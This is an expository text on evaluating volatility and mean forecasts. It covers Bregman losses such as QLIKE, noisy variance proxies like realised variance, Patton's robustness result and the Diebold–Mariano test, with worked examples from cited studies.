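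The innate estimator is the one that minimises the scoring loss. If an alternative estimator converges to different coefficient values, its total excess loss over an evaluation sample as long as the estimation sample grows in proportion to the sample size, so with enough data the innate estimator has the lower loss. If both converge to the same values, the comparison depends only on their precision, and maximum likelihood with a correct distribution is at least as precise as any rival.

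Likelihood-based estimation can reduce the loss considerably. In one simulation, Hansen and Dumitrescu forecast a standard normal variable with a constant under linex loss. With an asymmetry of $c=2$, the best constant is 1, the mean plus $c/2$ times the variance. The innate estimator averages $e^{2X}$ and takes half the logarithm, so a few large observations dominate it. The likelihood-based estimator adds the sample variance to the sample mean. The loss they attribute to estimation error is 44% lower for the likelihood-based estimator with 100 observations, and 78% lower in very large samples. If the variable is not normal, however, the best constant is not the mean plus the variance, so the likelihood-based estimator converges to the wrong value.

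Switching between Bregman losses is less risky than this, because they all target the mean. A forecaster who will be judged by squared error can fit with QLIKE without any conversion formula. The fit is consistent whatever the distribution, as long as the model for the mean is right.

For small errors in the model, Hansen and Dumitrescu find that the expected shortfall of the likelihood-based estimator is proportional to its variance plus the square of its bias. The same balance between bias and variance applies to the choice between two Bregman losses. In the earlier example, the forecast is $c\,x$ and the standard deviation is 1 at $x=1$ and 9 at $x=9$. If squared error scores the forecasts, the model is correct and there are 100 observations, parameter uncertainty adds 0.80 to the expected squared error after a least-squares fit but only 0.41 after a QLIKE fit, so QLIKE is the better loss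 for estimation here.

If the model is slightly wrong, with a mean of 1.1 at $x=1$ and 8.1 at $x=9$, the true ratios of mean to $x$ are 1.1 and 0.9, and no single $c$ fits both. The least-squares estimate approaches 0.902, the best value for squared error, while the QLIKE estimate approaches 1. The table shows how much each estimate's expected squared error exceeds that of the best $c$.

| Observations | Model | Least-squares fit | QLIKE fit |
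|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Correct | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 100 | Slightly wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | Slightly wrong | 0.08 | 0.43 |

At 100 observations, QLIKE's bias exactly offsets its advantage in precision. At 1,000, the variance is ten times smaller but the bias is unchanged, so least squares is far better. In this example, QLIKE is better as long as the two true ratios differ by less than $2/\sqrt n$. A larger sample therefore strengthens the case for estimating with the scoring loss, even though the model is no worse than before.

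Comparing the two fits gives some idea of which case applies. If the model is right, the two estimates of $c$ differ only by chance, with a standard error of about $0.98/\sqrt n$. At the break-even point the systematic difference equals one standard error, which a conventional 5% test would detect only about 17% of the time, so finding no difference is weak evidence that the mismatch is harmless. If the estimates differ by several standard errors, the bias is almost certainly the larger problem, and the scoring loss is the better choice.

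Hansen and Dumitrescu found the same pattern in volatility forecasts several days ahead. They compared fitting a model directly to the distant horizon with fitting it by maximum likelihood one day ahead and applying it repeatedly. The direct fit did better when the underlying model was misspecified, and maximum likelihood did better with a more flexible model, especially under an asymmetric loss. Other studies disagree about the benefit of matching the estimation loss to the evaluation loss. *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective* (Dumitrescu and Hansen, 2013) reports that Weiss and Andersen (1984) found that the estimation method can greatly affect ARIMA forecasts. González-Rivera and colleagues (2007) found no systematic gain from matching the losses in RiskMetrics, a volatility model with a fixed form.

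### Two recent comparisons on volatility data

Few studies change only the fitting loss, but Appiah, Trindade and Rachev (2026) come close in *Estimation History and Retransformation in Machine-Learning Range-Variance Forecasting*. They forecast the average variance over the next five trading days for 16 exchange-traded funds and trusts and five American shares, on 1,715 dates from January 2020 to October 2026. They measure the variance from each day's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. Two of their models forecast the variance as the exponential of a linear combination of the same 18 predictors. One minimises QLIKE. The other is a least-squares regression for the logarithm of the variance, with forecasts multiplied by the recent average ratio of outcome to forecast. They refit both models every month, either on the latest 1,008 days or on all data since 2004.

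| Training data | Fit | QLIKE | Squared error (×1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,008 days | Least squares on logs | −3.1967 | 10.44 |
| Latest 1,008 days | QLIKE | −3.1969 | 9.33 |
| All since 2004 | Least squares on logs | −3.2065 | 10.13 |
| All since 2004 | QLIKE | −3.2070 | 11.55 |

(The QLIKE values are negative because Appiah and colleagues use the short form, $Y/f+\log f$.) Fitting with the scoring loss gained almost nothing. The difference in the longer sample is 0.0005, with a p-value of 0.84. This is probably because the two fits weight errors in nearly the same way. For a small error, $(\log y-\log f)^2$ is close to $(y-f)^2/f^2$, which is about twice QLIKE in its full form. The two fits differ in their target, since a log regression does not estimate the mean, but the scaling step corrects most of that difference. Without scaling, the log regression's QLIKE in the longer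 sample is −3.1962, so scaling improves it by 0.0103, about twenty times the gain from switching to a QLIKE fit.

The squared errors are a weak basis for comparing the two fits, because the fit with the lower error changes with the training sample and a few dates can dominate the errors. When Appiah and colleagues compared the linear regression with a tree-based method, forecasts from 21 April 2020 alone accounted for 66% of the difference in squared error. A simpler log regression with three predictors had about half the squared error of either model in the table, and a slightly worse QLIKE.

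Neither model uses squared error on the variance itself, where the theory predicts the greatest loss of precision. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) provides evidence on this from daily variances, computed from five-minute returns, for 40 American shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The benchmark is the HAR (heterogeneous autoregressive) model, a regression on averages over the past day, week and month, which Brini refits every day by least squares on the latest 1,000 days, using different scales. The table shows the QLIKE of two versions relative to the version in logarithms, averaged over the 50 assets. In the table, volatility means the square root of the variance.

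| Scale of the regression | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.187 | 1.137 | 1.049 |
| Volatility | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |

One day ahead, least squares on the variance has a QLIKE 19% higher than least squares on the log variance, while least squares on volatility does as well as the log version. This is consistent with how the losses weight errors. Squared error on the variance weights all errors equally. For small errors, squared error on volatility is close to $(y-f)^2/(4f)$, which has the same weighting as the Poisson loss, and squared error on the log variance has a weighting close to that of QLIKE. But changing the scale also changes the predictors, so the weights may not explain the whole gap.

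At 22 days the ranking of the two versions reverses, and the target is again one likely reason. The square of an expected volatility is lower than the expected variance, and the gap grows with the uncertainty about volatility, which is greater a month ahead than a day ahead. QLIKE penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. A regression with variance as the target avoids this downward bias, but its coefficients are noisier.

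## Scoring variance forecasts when the variance is never observed

Brini scored forecasts against daily variances estimated from five-minute returns, because nobody can observe the conditional variance of a return, even after the day is over. Each day has only one daily return, and a single draw is not enough to determine the spread of its distribution. Patton lists other unobservable targets, such as an economy's true growth rate (as opposed to the announced one) and the probability that a borrower defaults.

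Forecasters get around this by using a variance proxy, an observable quantity whose conditional mean equals the variance. The proxy is far too high on some days and far too low on others. When two forecasts are compared under a Bregman loss, this noise averages out. Under most other losses, it can make a bad forecast score better than the true variance, and collecting more data does not help.

### Squared returns, realised variance and the daily range

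The simplest proxy is the squared return. If the mean return is zero, $r_t^2$ has conditional mean $\sigma_t^2$, the true variance. But it is very noisy. With normal returns, its standard deviation is about 1.4 times the true variance.

Realised variance uses prices from within the day. Split the day into $m$ intervals with log returns $r_1,\dots,r_m$, which add up to the daily return $r$, and sum their squares. The two proxies are related by

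$$r^2=\sum_{i} r_i^2+2\sum_{i<j} r_i r_j.$$

If the intraday returns have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the cross products have mean zero, so both proxies have the same mean. The squared return is noisier because it includes the cross products. Suppose the four returns in a day are 1, −0.5, 0.5 and −1 percent. The squared daily return is zero even though the price moved during the day, while the realised variance is 2.5.

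The third proxy is the daily range, the log of the day's highest price minus the log of its lowest. It needs only these two prices, which newspapers printed long before anyone stored intraday prices. If the log price follows a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) without drift, the squared range has a mean of $4\log 2\approx 2.77$ times the variance, so dividing it by that constant gives an unbiased proxy. The correction depends on the assumed price process, which Patton counts as a drawback.

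Under the same process, with constant variance within the day, the variance of the proxy is $2\sigma^4$ for the squared return and $2\sigma^4/m$ for realised variance from $m$ intraday returns. For the adjusted range it is $0.41\sigma^4$, about the same as for realised variance from five intraday returns.

### Why the noise drops out of a Bregman comparison

Take two forecasts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and let $y$ be the proxy. Subtracting one Bregman loss from the other removes $\varphi(y)$, the only term that is not linear in $y$:

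$$L(y,f_1)-L(y,f_2)=\big[\varphi(f_2)-\varphi(f_1)+\varphi'(f_1)f_1-\varphi'(f_2)f_2\big]+\big[\varphi'(f_2)-\varphi'(f_1)\big]\,y.$$

Both brackets are known when the forecasts are made. The expected difference therefore depends on the proxy only through its conditional mean, $\sigma^2$, so replacing the proxy with the true variance leaves it unchanged.

For QLIKE, the loss of $f_1$ minus the loss of $f_2$ is $\log(f_1/f_2)+(1/f_1-1/f_2)\,y$. If the true variance is 2 and the forecasts are $f_1=1$ and $f_2=3$, this is $-1.099+0.667\,y$. It averages 0.235 for every unbiased proxy $y$, so the forecast of 3 has the lower expected loss.

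Absolute error, by contrast, can rank variance forecasts incorrectly when the squared return stands in for the true variance. Suppose the true variance is 2, and one forecast is 2 and another is 1. Against the true variance, their absolute errors are 0 and 1. Against the squared return, if returns are normal, their expected absolute errors are 1.94 and 1.72, so the forecast of 1 scores better than the correct forecast.

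In his 2011 volatility paper in the *Journal of Econometrics*, Patton calls a loss robust if expected loss ranks any two forecasts, even if both are imperfect, the same way with the true conditional variance as with any conditionally unbiased proxy. This definition does not concern outliers, so squared error is robust even though it is very sensitive to them.

Hansen and Lunde (2006), in *Consistent ranking of volatility models*, had already found a sufficient condition, the one behind the quick derivative check: the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outcome must not contain the forecast. If it does not, it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, and a difference whose second derivative is zero is a straight line in $y$. Patton proved that, under some smoothness conditions and for losses that are smallest when forecast and outcome coincide, a loss is robust if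 and only if it has the form

$$L(y,f)=\tilde C(f)+B(y)+C(f)\,(y-f),$$

where $C$ is strictly decreasing and $\tilde C$ is an antiderivative of $C$. Setting $C=-\varphi'$, $\tilde C=-\varphi$ and $B=\varphi$ turns this into the Bregman formula. A decreasing $C$ corresponds to an increasing $\varphi'$, that is, to a convex generator. Choosing another $B$ only adds a term without the forecast.

The proof shows that each of three conditions implies the next, and the last implies the first. A loss of the form above is robust, by Hansen and Lunde's argument. If a loss is robust, the forecast that does best against the proxy also does best against the true variance. That forecast is the conditional variance, because the best forecast of a known number is the number itself. A loss for which the conditional variance is the best forecast must have the form above, for much the same reason as in Savage's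 theorem.

The result is specific to means. Other moments are means of other powers of the return, and Holzmann and Klar, in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, extend the argument to them and to ratios of moments. They also report that Hoga and Dimitriadis proved in 2022 that only the mean allows an exact match of this kind when the proxy simply replaces the outcome in the loss.

### What the other losses select

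Many researchers replaced squared error with a milder loss, such as absolute error or squared error on logarithms, because they worried that a few extreme returns would decide their comparisons. Patton worked out which forecast minimizes each of these losses on average, and the table gives that forecast as a multiple of the true variance. The first two columns of numbers use squared daily returns, and the last three assume the simple price process described above. Some entries are approximations or come from simulations.

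| Loss | Squared return, Student-t (6 d.f.) | Squared return, normal | Daily range | 13 intraday returns | 78 intraday returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, QLIKE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(\log y-\log f)^2$ | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| $(\sqrt y-\sqrt f)^2$ | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| $\lvert y-f\rvert$ | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| $(y/f-1)^2$ | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
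| $\lvert y/f-1\rvert$ | 2.73 | 2.36 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

With normal returns, the targets range from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it, and fatter tails widen the range. Patton uses this spread to explain why several well-known studies that scored the same volatility models with different losses found that the best model depended on the loss. Gneiting's simulation, in which constant forecasts beat the true variance, shows the same effect.

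The direction of the error depends on whether the slope $\partial L/\partial f$ is convex or concave in the outcome $y$. For a Bregman loss the slope is linear in $y$, so noise in $y$ does not change the average slope. For the squared log difference the slope is convex in $y$, so noise makes the average slope positive at the true variance. The expected loss is therefore rising there, and the best forecast is below the true variance. For $(y/f-1)^2$ the slope is concave in $y$, and the best forecast is above the true variance.

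A less noisy proxy distorts the best forecast less. Under the loss $(y/f-1)^2$, the best forecast is the true variance $\sigma^2$ multiplied by $1+\operatorname{Var}(y)/\sigma^4$, where $y$ is the proxy. For realised variance computed from $m$ returns, this factor is $1+2/m$, which is 3 for a single return, 1.15 for 13 half-hour returns (a New York trading day) and 1.03 for 78 five-minute returns.

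Even with five-minute data, the choice of loss can matter. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, tested this with three more realistic price processes. Two of them, in which volatility drifts within the day, gave nearly the same figures as the table. In the third, volatility has two components and prices behave almost as if they jumped. With five-minute returns from this process, the best forecast was 0.35 times the expected variance under absolute error, 0.41 times under the squared log difference, and 6.7 times under $(y/f-1)^2$. The distortions under absolute error and $(y/f-1)^2$ are worse than those from plain squared returns under normality. Under squared error and QLIKE, the ratio stayed at 1.00.

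### Scoring the forecasts

The first step is to choose a proxy for the unobserved variance. Realised variance from half-hour returns is a reasonable default where intraday prices exist. Shorter intervals reduce the noise in the proxy further, but Patton and Sheppard warn that five-minute prices can suffer from microstructure noise (small price movements caused by the mechanics of trading, such as the bounce between buying and selling prices). Microstructure noise makes neighbouring returns correlated, so their cross products no longer average zero. Where only daily data exist, the range is usually a better proxy than the squared return.

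The proxy should also be unbiased for the variance being forecast, because the theoretical case for scoring with proxies rests on this condition (Li and Patton, 2013). The condition is easy to violate. For example, realised variance from trading hours omits overnight price changes, so it is too low for a forecast of close-to-close variance. Such a bias can reverse a ranking. In the example with forecasts of 1 and 3 and a true variance of 2, QLIKE favours the forecast of 1 when the proxy averages less than 1.65, as it does if it misses a fifth of the variance.

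The squared return is a noisy but unbiased measure of the variance if the mean return is zero, so it can be used to check another proxy for bias. One can regress the daily squared return minus the proxy on a constant and the variance forecast. If the proxy is unbiased, both coefficients should be close to zero. If the constant is zero but the slope is not, the proxy misses a roughly fixed share of the variance and can be rescaled.

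The forecaster chooses a loss from the Bregman family and averages it for each forecast over the same days, using the same proxy. If the proxy can be zero, as a squared return can, a forecaster using QLIKE needs its short form, $\log f+y/f$.

The averages should never be compared across proxies. By the earlier split into noise and distance, the expected loss of a forecast against a proxy is

$$E\,L(y,f)=E\,L(y,\sigma^2)+L(\sigma^2,f),$$

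and the first term measures only how noisy the proxy is. The table shows the expected QLIKE of three forecasts when the true variance is 2 and returns are normal.

| Forecast | True variance | Squared return | 13 intraday returns | 78 intraday returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 1.577 | 0.386 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.270 | 0.079 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.342 | 0.151 | 0.085 |

Within each column the differences are identical. But a perfect forecast scored against squared returns has more than three times the loss of a forecast of 1 scored against half-hour data. (The short form is linear in $y$, so its expected level does not depend on the proxy, though it does depend on how volatile the period was.)

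The same effect once gave volatility models a poor reputation. Forecasters often summarise a forecast by the $R^2$ from a regression of the outcome on the forecast, which is the share of the outcome's variation that the forecast explains. In the GARCH process that Patton and Sheppard simulate, with $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.10$, $\beta=0.85$ and normal innovations, a perfect forecast explains 9% of the variation in squared returns, 57% of the variation in realised variance computed from 13 returns, and 89% when it is computed from 78 returns. Patton credits Andersen and Bollerslev with making this point in 1998. The noise does not change the ranking of forecasts by this $R^2$, as Meddahi showed in 2001, but it can change the ranking by the $R^2$ of a regression in logarithms.

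That regression, named after Mincer and Zarnowitz, also tests a single forecast, because a correct forecast gives a constant of zero and a slope of one. Taking square roots or logarithms to reduce the influence of large returns makes the test invalid. Patton and Sheppard show that for a perfect forecast and normal returns, regressing $|r|$ on $\sqrt f$ gives a slope of 0.80 instead of 1, and regressing $\log r^2$ on $\log f$ gives a constant of −1.27 instead of 0, so with enough data either test will reject a perfect forecast. They recommend keeping the original scale and dividing both sides of the regression by the forecast, which gives volatile days less weight. With 100 days of squared returns, a test that should reject a perfect forecast 5% of the time rejected it 23% of the time in its usual form and 11% after the division.

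### Why a better proxy gives a sharper comparison

All unbiased proxies lead to the same ranking in the long run, but some get there much sooner. Given the past, the loss difference is a constant plus a slope times the proxy, so its variance is

$$\big[\varphi'(f_2)-\varphi'(f_1)\big]^2\operatorname{Var}(y\mid\mathcal F_{t-1}).$$

The slope does not depend on the proxy. Holzmann and Klar prove that if one unbiased proxy has a smaller conditional variance than another, its loss differences also vary less, both given the past and over the whole sample. The average difference is unchanged and its standard error is smaller, so a test has more power to detect a real difference.

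If the true variance is 2 and the two forecasts are 1 and 3, the difference in their QLIKE losses has a mean of 0.235 and a standard deviation of 1.89 when squared returns are the variance proxy. The average difference takes about 260 days to reach two standard errors. Using the daily range instead reduces this to about 53 days, and using 13 intraday returns per day reduces it to 20.

Holzmann and Klar simulated 1,500 days of a GARCH(1,1) process and computed 1,000 one-day forecasts from an estimated GARCH(1,1) model and from estimated ARCH models with one, two and seven lags, which only approximate the process. The table gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic, the average loss difference divided by its standard error, for each ARCH model against the GARCH model. Positive values mean that the GARCH model did better, and values above about 2 are conventionally significant.

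| Proxy and loss | ARCH(1) | ARCH(2) | ARCH(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared return, squared error | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Realised variance (5 min), squared error | 3.98 | 3.92 | 3.51 |
| Realised variance (5 min), QLIKE | 5.59 | 5.52 | 4.39 |

With squared returns and squared error, 1,000 days are not enough to show that the correct model is better. These figures come from one simulated series, but averages over 500 series showed the same pattern. In Patton and Sheppard's simulations of the Mincer–Zarnowitz test, 100 days of realised variance from 13 returns had about the same power as 1,000 days of squared returns.

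Fat-tailed intraday returns reduce the gain from using realised variance. Holzmann and Klar also simulated skewed intraday returns with a kurtosis of about 270, which produce daily returns with a kurtosis of only 5.7. The power fell for both proxies, but more for realised variance. The earlier formula for $r^2$ explains this. When intraday returns are independent, realised variance removes the cross products, which contribute at most $2\sigma^4$ to the variance of the squared return, whatever the distribution. That is nearly all of the noise when returns are normal. In this simulation, the squared return has a variance of $4.7\sigma^4$ and realised variance from 100 returns still has a variance of $2.7\sigma^4$, because a few large price movements dominate both.

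### Why QLIKE usually has more power

The last two rows of the table differ only in the loss. Holzmann and Klar know of no theorem that explains the advantage of QLIKE, but the reasoning about estimation roughly carries over. Suppose one forecast is perfect and the other has small errors $e_t$. The loss difference on day $t$ has a mean of about half the curvature weight times $e_t^2$, and a standard deviation of about the weight times $|e_t|$ times the standard deviation of the proxy. The ratio of the total expected difference to its standard deviation is largest when the weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the proxy. For squared returns, and for realised variance under the simple price process, that variance is proportional to $\sigma_t^4$, so the best weight is that of QLIKE.

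QLIKE and intraday data can each greatly reduce the number of days needed to detect a biased forecast. Suppose the variance is 1 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the tenth, returns are normally distributed, and a forecast is always 20% too high. If the proxy for the variance is the squared daily return, the forecast's average loss exceeds a perfect forecast's by two standard errors after about 910 days under QLIKE and 6,800 under squared error. If the proxy is the sum of 13 squared intraday returns, it takes about 70 and 550 days. Squared error needs more days because it puts almost all of the weight on the volatile days, when the proxy is noisiest.

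Patton and Sheppard compared how well tests based on six losses from the power family, with $k$ from −3 to 4, could tell two variance forecasts apart. One forecast was the true GARCH variance and the other came from a GARCH model with the wrong persistence. They multiplied both by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 6%, so that neither forecast was perfect. QLIKE had the highest power in three of the four combinations of proxy and sample size that they plot in detail. Averaged over the different degrees of wrong persistence, power peaked near $k=0$ in every case except 100 days of squared returns. When the forecasts were equally good, the test with $k=4$ rejected equal accuracy only 2% or 3% of the time instead of 5%, which suggests that its statistic did not have the expected distribution.

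The likely cause is that returns have too few finite moments. With squared returns as the proxy, the usual test under squared error requires returns to have slightly more than eight finite moments, and larger values of $k$ require more. Actual returns have fatter tails than the normal innovations in this simulation, so Patton and Sheppard expect losses with $k$ of 2 or more to do worse in practice than they did here.

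Holzmann and Klar compared five models on hourly prices of Bitcoin, Ethereum and XRP over 1,261 days, using the sum of each day's 24 squared hourly returns as the variance proxy. (Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock, so there is no overnight gap.) Under QLIKE, the tests had considerably more power with this proxy than with squared daily returns. Under squared error, the hourly proxy made little difference for Bitcoin. QLIKE separated the models better than squared error for Bitcoin and Ethereum, but squared error separated them better for XRP, which Holzmann and Klar found somewhat surprising.

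### The objection that robust losses contradict each other

Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, challenge the use of only robust losses. They show that two robust losses can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders, and propose two likelihood-based alternatives, one using a Student-t distribution for daily data and the other an F distribution for realised variance. Neither is exactly robust to noise in the proxy, but both are robust in the older sense of being less sensitive to outliers.

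Squared error and QLIKE can rank the same forecasts differently even when the true variance is observed, so the proxy does not cause the contradiction. Suppose the true variance is 2. Forecasts of 1.1 and 3 have squared errors of 0.81 and 1, so the low forecast is better by that measure, but their QLIKE losses are 0.220 and 0.072, which makes the high forecast better. A noisy proxy leaves both rankings unchanged. Patton's definition of robustness requires only that each loss rank forecasts the same way with the proxy as with the true variance, not that two losses agree. Patton says so, and squared error and QLIKE disagree in his own comparison of forecasts for IBM shares.

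The proposed losses resist outliers, but a loss based on a t-distribution, like the Student-t fit, targets the variance only if the assumed distribution is right. Otherwise it can give a better score to a forecast that is too high or too low every day than to the true variance.

Reschenhofer and colleagues have a stronger case when the proxy is accurate. For realised variance, they also allow squared error on logarithms. With 78 well-behaved intraday returns, the best forecast under that loss is only about 2% below the variance, so two forecasts that differ by much more than that will usually be ranked as they would be if the variance were observed. But the forecaster has to know that the intraday returns are well behaved, because in Patton and Sheppard's process with near-jumps, the best forecast under the same loss was less than half the variance.

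### Covariance matrices

An investor with several assets needs a forecast $H$ of the whole covariance matrix, and the proxy is then a matrix $S$, such as the outer product of the day's returns, $rr'$, or a sum of such products over intraday intervals. Laurent, Rombouts and Violante (2013), in *On loss functions and ranking forecasting performances of multivariate volatility models*, derive the necessary and sufficient form for losses that keep the right order when the proxy is noisy. It is again of the Bregman type. They also find that the size of the distortion under other losses depends on how accurate the proxy is. The generator $\operatorname{tr}(S^2)$, the sum of all squared entries, gives the sum of squared differences between the entries of $S$ and $H$. The generator $-\log|S|$, where $|S|$ is the determinant, gives the matrix version of QLIKE for $K$ assets:

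$$L(S,H)=\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}S)-\log|H^{-1}S|-K.$$

With one asset this is $y/f-\log(y/f)-1$. Violante (2010), in *Essays on Multivariate Volatility Forecasting*, discourages using the outer product of daily returns, $rr'$, as the proxy $S$ because it is extremely noisy and is not positive definite even for two assets. Returns of 1 and 2 give a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), whose determinant is zero, so $-\log|S|$ is infinite. Dropping that term, as for a zero return, leaves $\log|H|+r'H^{-1}r$ apart from a constant, which is the loss from the normal likelihood.

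Matrices leave more freedom than single variances, because a loss can weight the errors in different entries in many ways. Patton and Sheppard also discuss a more practical score, which takes the portfolio that would have the smallest variance if the forecast were right and measures the variance that portfolio turns out to have. The true covariance matrix gives the smallest expected variance, and the score is linear in $S$, so noise in an unbiased proxy does not change the ranking. But many different matrices lead to the same portfolio. Doubling every entry of $H$, for example, leaves the weights unchanged, so a forecast can get a perfect score while overstating every variance by a factor of two.

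## Comparing rival forecasts when Bregman losses disagree

Squared error and QLIKE can rank two imperfect forecasts in opposite orders, even though the conditional mean is the optimal forecast under both. Patton derived conditions that rule this out, but they are so strict that disagreement is common in practice.

### When every Bregman loss gives the same ranking

Patton proves that the ranking by squared error holds under every Bregman loss if three conditions are met: one forecaster has all the other's information plus some useful information of their own, both forecasters' models give the correct mean for the information they use, and both models use the true coefficients rather than estimates.

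The proof starts from the expected loss of a forecast $A$ that equals the mean of $Y$ given forecaster A's information:

$$E\,L(Y,A) = E\,\varphi(Y) - E\,\varphi(A) - E\big[\varphi'(A)(Y-A)\big].$$

Forecaster A knows $\varphi'(A)$ when making the forecast, and the error $Y-A$ has a mean of zero given what A knows, so the last term vanishes. The same holds for a forecast $B$ that is correct for B's information. Subtracting one expected loss from the other gives

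$$E\,L(Y,A) - E\,L(Y,B) = E\,\varphi(B) - E\,\varphi(A).$$

The outcome no longer appears, so the ranking of two correct forecasts depends only on how the forecasts are distributed. Suppose forecaster A knows everything forecaster B knows. Then the forecast $B$ is the average of the forecasts A might make, given B's information. For a convex function, the value at an average is never above the average of the values, so $E\,\varphi(B)\le E\,\varphi(A)$ for every generator $\varphi$. Forecaster A's expected loss is therefore no higher than B's under any Bregman loss.

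Forecasters A and B predict an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. B knows only these probabilities and always forecasts the mean, 2. A also sees a signal that rules out a 6 half the time, and forecasts 1 when it does and 3 when it doesn't. B's expected loss is higher than A's by 1 under squared error and by 0.144 under QLIKE.

The forecaster with the lower expected squared error therefore has more information, and also has the lower expected loss under every other Bregman loss. A second Bregman loss adds no information about the ranking, although it can change how many observations a test needs.

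The conditions are slightly stronger than necessary. The less informed forecaster may use a wrong or badly estimated model, because the conditional mean given the larger information set beats any forecast made from part of that information. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, credit this version to Tsyplakov. They also point out that if one forecast always lies between the conditional mean and the other forecast, it wins under every Bregman loss, because expected loss rises as a forecast moves away from the mean in either direction.

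Patton illustrates the agreement with a series that depends on its last five values, with coefficients 0.8, 0.3, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 and normal shocks of variance 1. He compares the best forecasts from one, two and five lags. Their expected squared errors are 1.21, 1.18 and 1, and their ranking is the same under every exponential loss he plots, with $a$ from −1 to 1.

### Breaking the conditions one at a time

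Patton then uses the same series to compare two forecasts from incorrect models. One is a random walk, which forecasts the last value, $Y_{t-1}$, and the other is the average of the last two values. Neither has any coefficients to estimate, and the second uses all the information in the first, so only the condition about correct models fails. The random walk does better when $a$ is near zero, and the average does better when $a$ is further from zero.

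Because the series is normal, one can calculate the expected losses exactly. Under squared error they are 1.31 for the random walk and 1.34 for the two-period average, and the ranking switches at $a=\pm0.39$. Both forecasts stray too far from the long-run mean. When the random walk forecast is 1 above the mean, the outcome is on average only 0.85 above it, while for the two-period average the figure is 0.88. This error grows with distance from the mean, and a loss with $a$ far from zero puts most of its weight on very high or very low forecasts. The two-period average has a smaller systematic error there, which outweighs its slightly larger errors elsewhere.

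To isolate estimation error, Patton fits models with two and five lags by least squares, each time on the latest 36 observations, the equivalent of three years of monthly data. The five-lag model is correct but has three more coefficients to estimate. Over 10,000 simulated values, the five-lag model has the lower average loss when $a$ is near zero, and the two-lag model does when $|a|$ is above about 0.4. A likely reason is that a wrong coefficient distorts forecasts most when the series is far from its mean, and losses with large $|a|$ weight those periods most heavily.

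The third case gives two forecasters different information. The outcome is

$$Y = X + W + Z,$$

where $X$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, $W$ is −5 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, and $Z$ is standard normal noise. The "local" forecaster sees $X$, and the "crisis" forecaster sees $W$. Both report the correct mean given what they know, so the local forecaster says 0.75 or −1.25, and the crisis forecaster says 0 or −5. The table gives each one's expected loss in excess of a forecaster who sees both signals.

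| Exponential loss | Local forecaster | Crisis forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| $a=-0.5$ | 3.84 | 1.59 |
| $a=0$ (squared error) | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| $a=0.5$ | 0.65 | 0.97 |

A negative $a$ penalises errors at low values more heavily, so missing a crisis adds a lot to the loss. A positive $a$ penalises them less, and once $a$ exceeds 0.12 the regular signal becomes more valuable than the rare one. Patton describes this switch as coming at zero, but squared error, which corresponds to $a = 0$, still favours the crisis forecaster.

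Bregman losses can agree even when the forecasts use different information. Patton shows that if the outcome and both forecasts are normally distributed, and both forecasts are correct for their information, all the exponential losses rank the forecasts the same way. This extends to the whole Bregman family through the formula $E\,\varphi(B)-E\,\varphi(A)$, because two normal forecasts with the same mean differ only in their variance, and the more variable one has the larger average $\varphi$ for every convex $\varphi$. Variance forecasts are always positive, so they cannot be normal, and the result does not apply to volatility comparisons.

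These three cases are built to break one condition each. Patton also simulates a more realistic case, with 10,000 observations of a series as persistent as inflation or long-term bond yields:

$$Y_t = Y_{t-1} - 0.02Y_{t-2} - 0.02Y_{t-3} - 0.01Y_{t-4} - 0.01Y_{t-5} + \varepsilon_t.$$

One forecast is the random walk, which is slightly wrong, and the other comes from a correct five-lag model fitted by least squares to the latest 100 observations. The random walk has the lower squared-error loss. The true equation pulls the series back towards its mean of zero by only about 6% of the distance each period, so ignoring the pull adds less error than estimating six coefficients. But ignoring it adds more error when the series is far from zero, and there the estimated model is better. The estimated model has the lower loss under the losses with generator $|u|^k$ once $k$ exceeds about 3.5, and under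 the exponential losses once $a$ exceeds about 0.5 in absolute value.

### Testing a difference in loss

The choice of loss can decide which forecast ranks first, so a forecaster should choose the loss before looking at the results. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* gives the same advice, because anyone who chooses the loss afterwards can manipulate the ranking. The outcome series and the evaluation period should also be chosen in advance, as should the proxy if the target is a variance.

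The next step is to compute the difference in loss for each period of the evaluation sample,

$$d_t = L(y_t,A_t) - L(y_t,B_t),$$

and to average these over the $M$ periods. A negative average $\bar d$ favours forecast A. The Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, compares this average with its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/M}},\qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(1-\frac{j}{J+1}\Big)\hat\gamma_j.$$

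Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the sample variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_j$ is their sample covariance with the differences $j$ periods earlier. The Newey–West weights in the sum shrink as the lag grows and keep the estimate from becoming negative. If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, the statistic is approximately standard normal in a large sample, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

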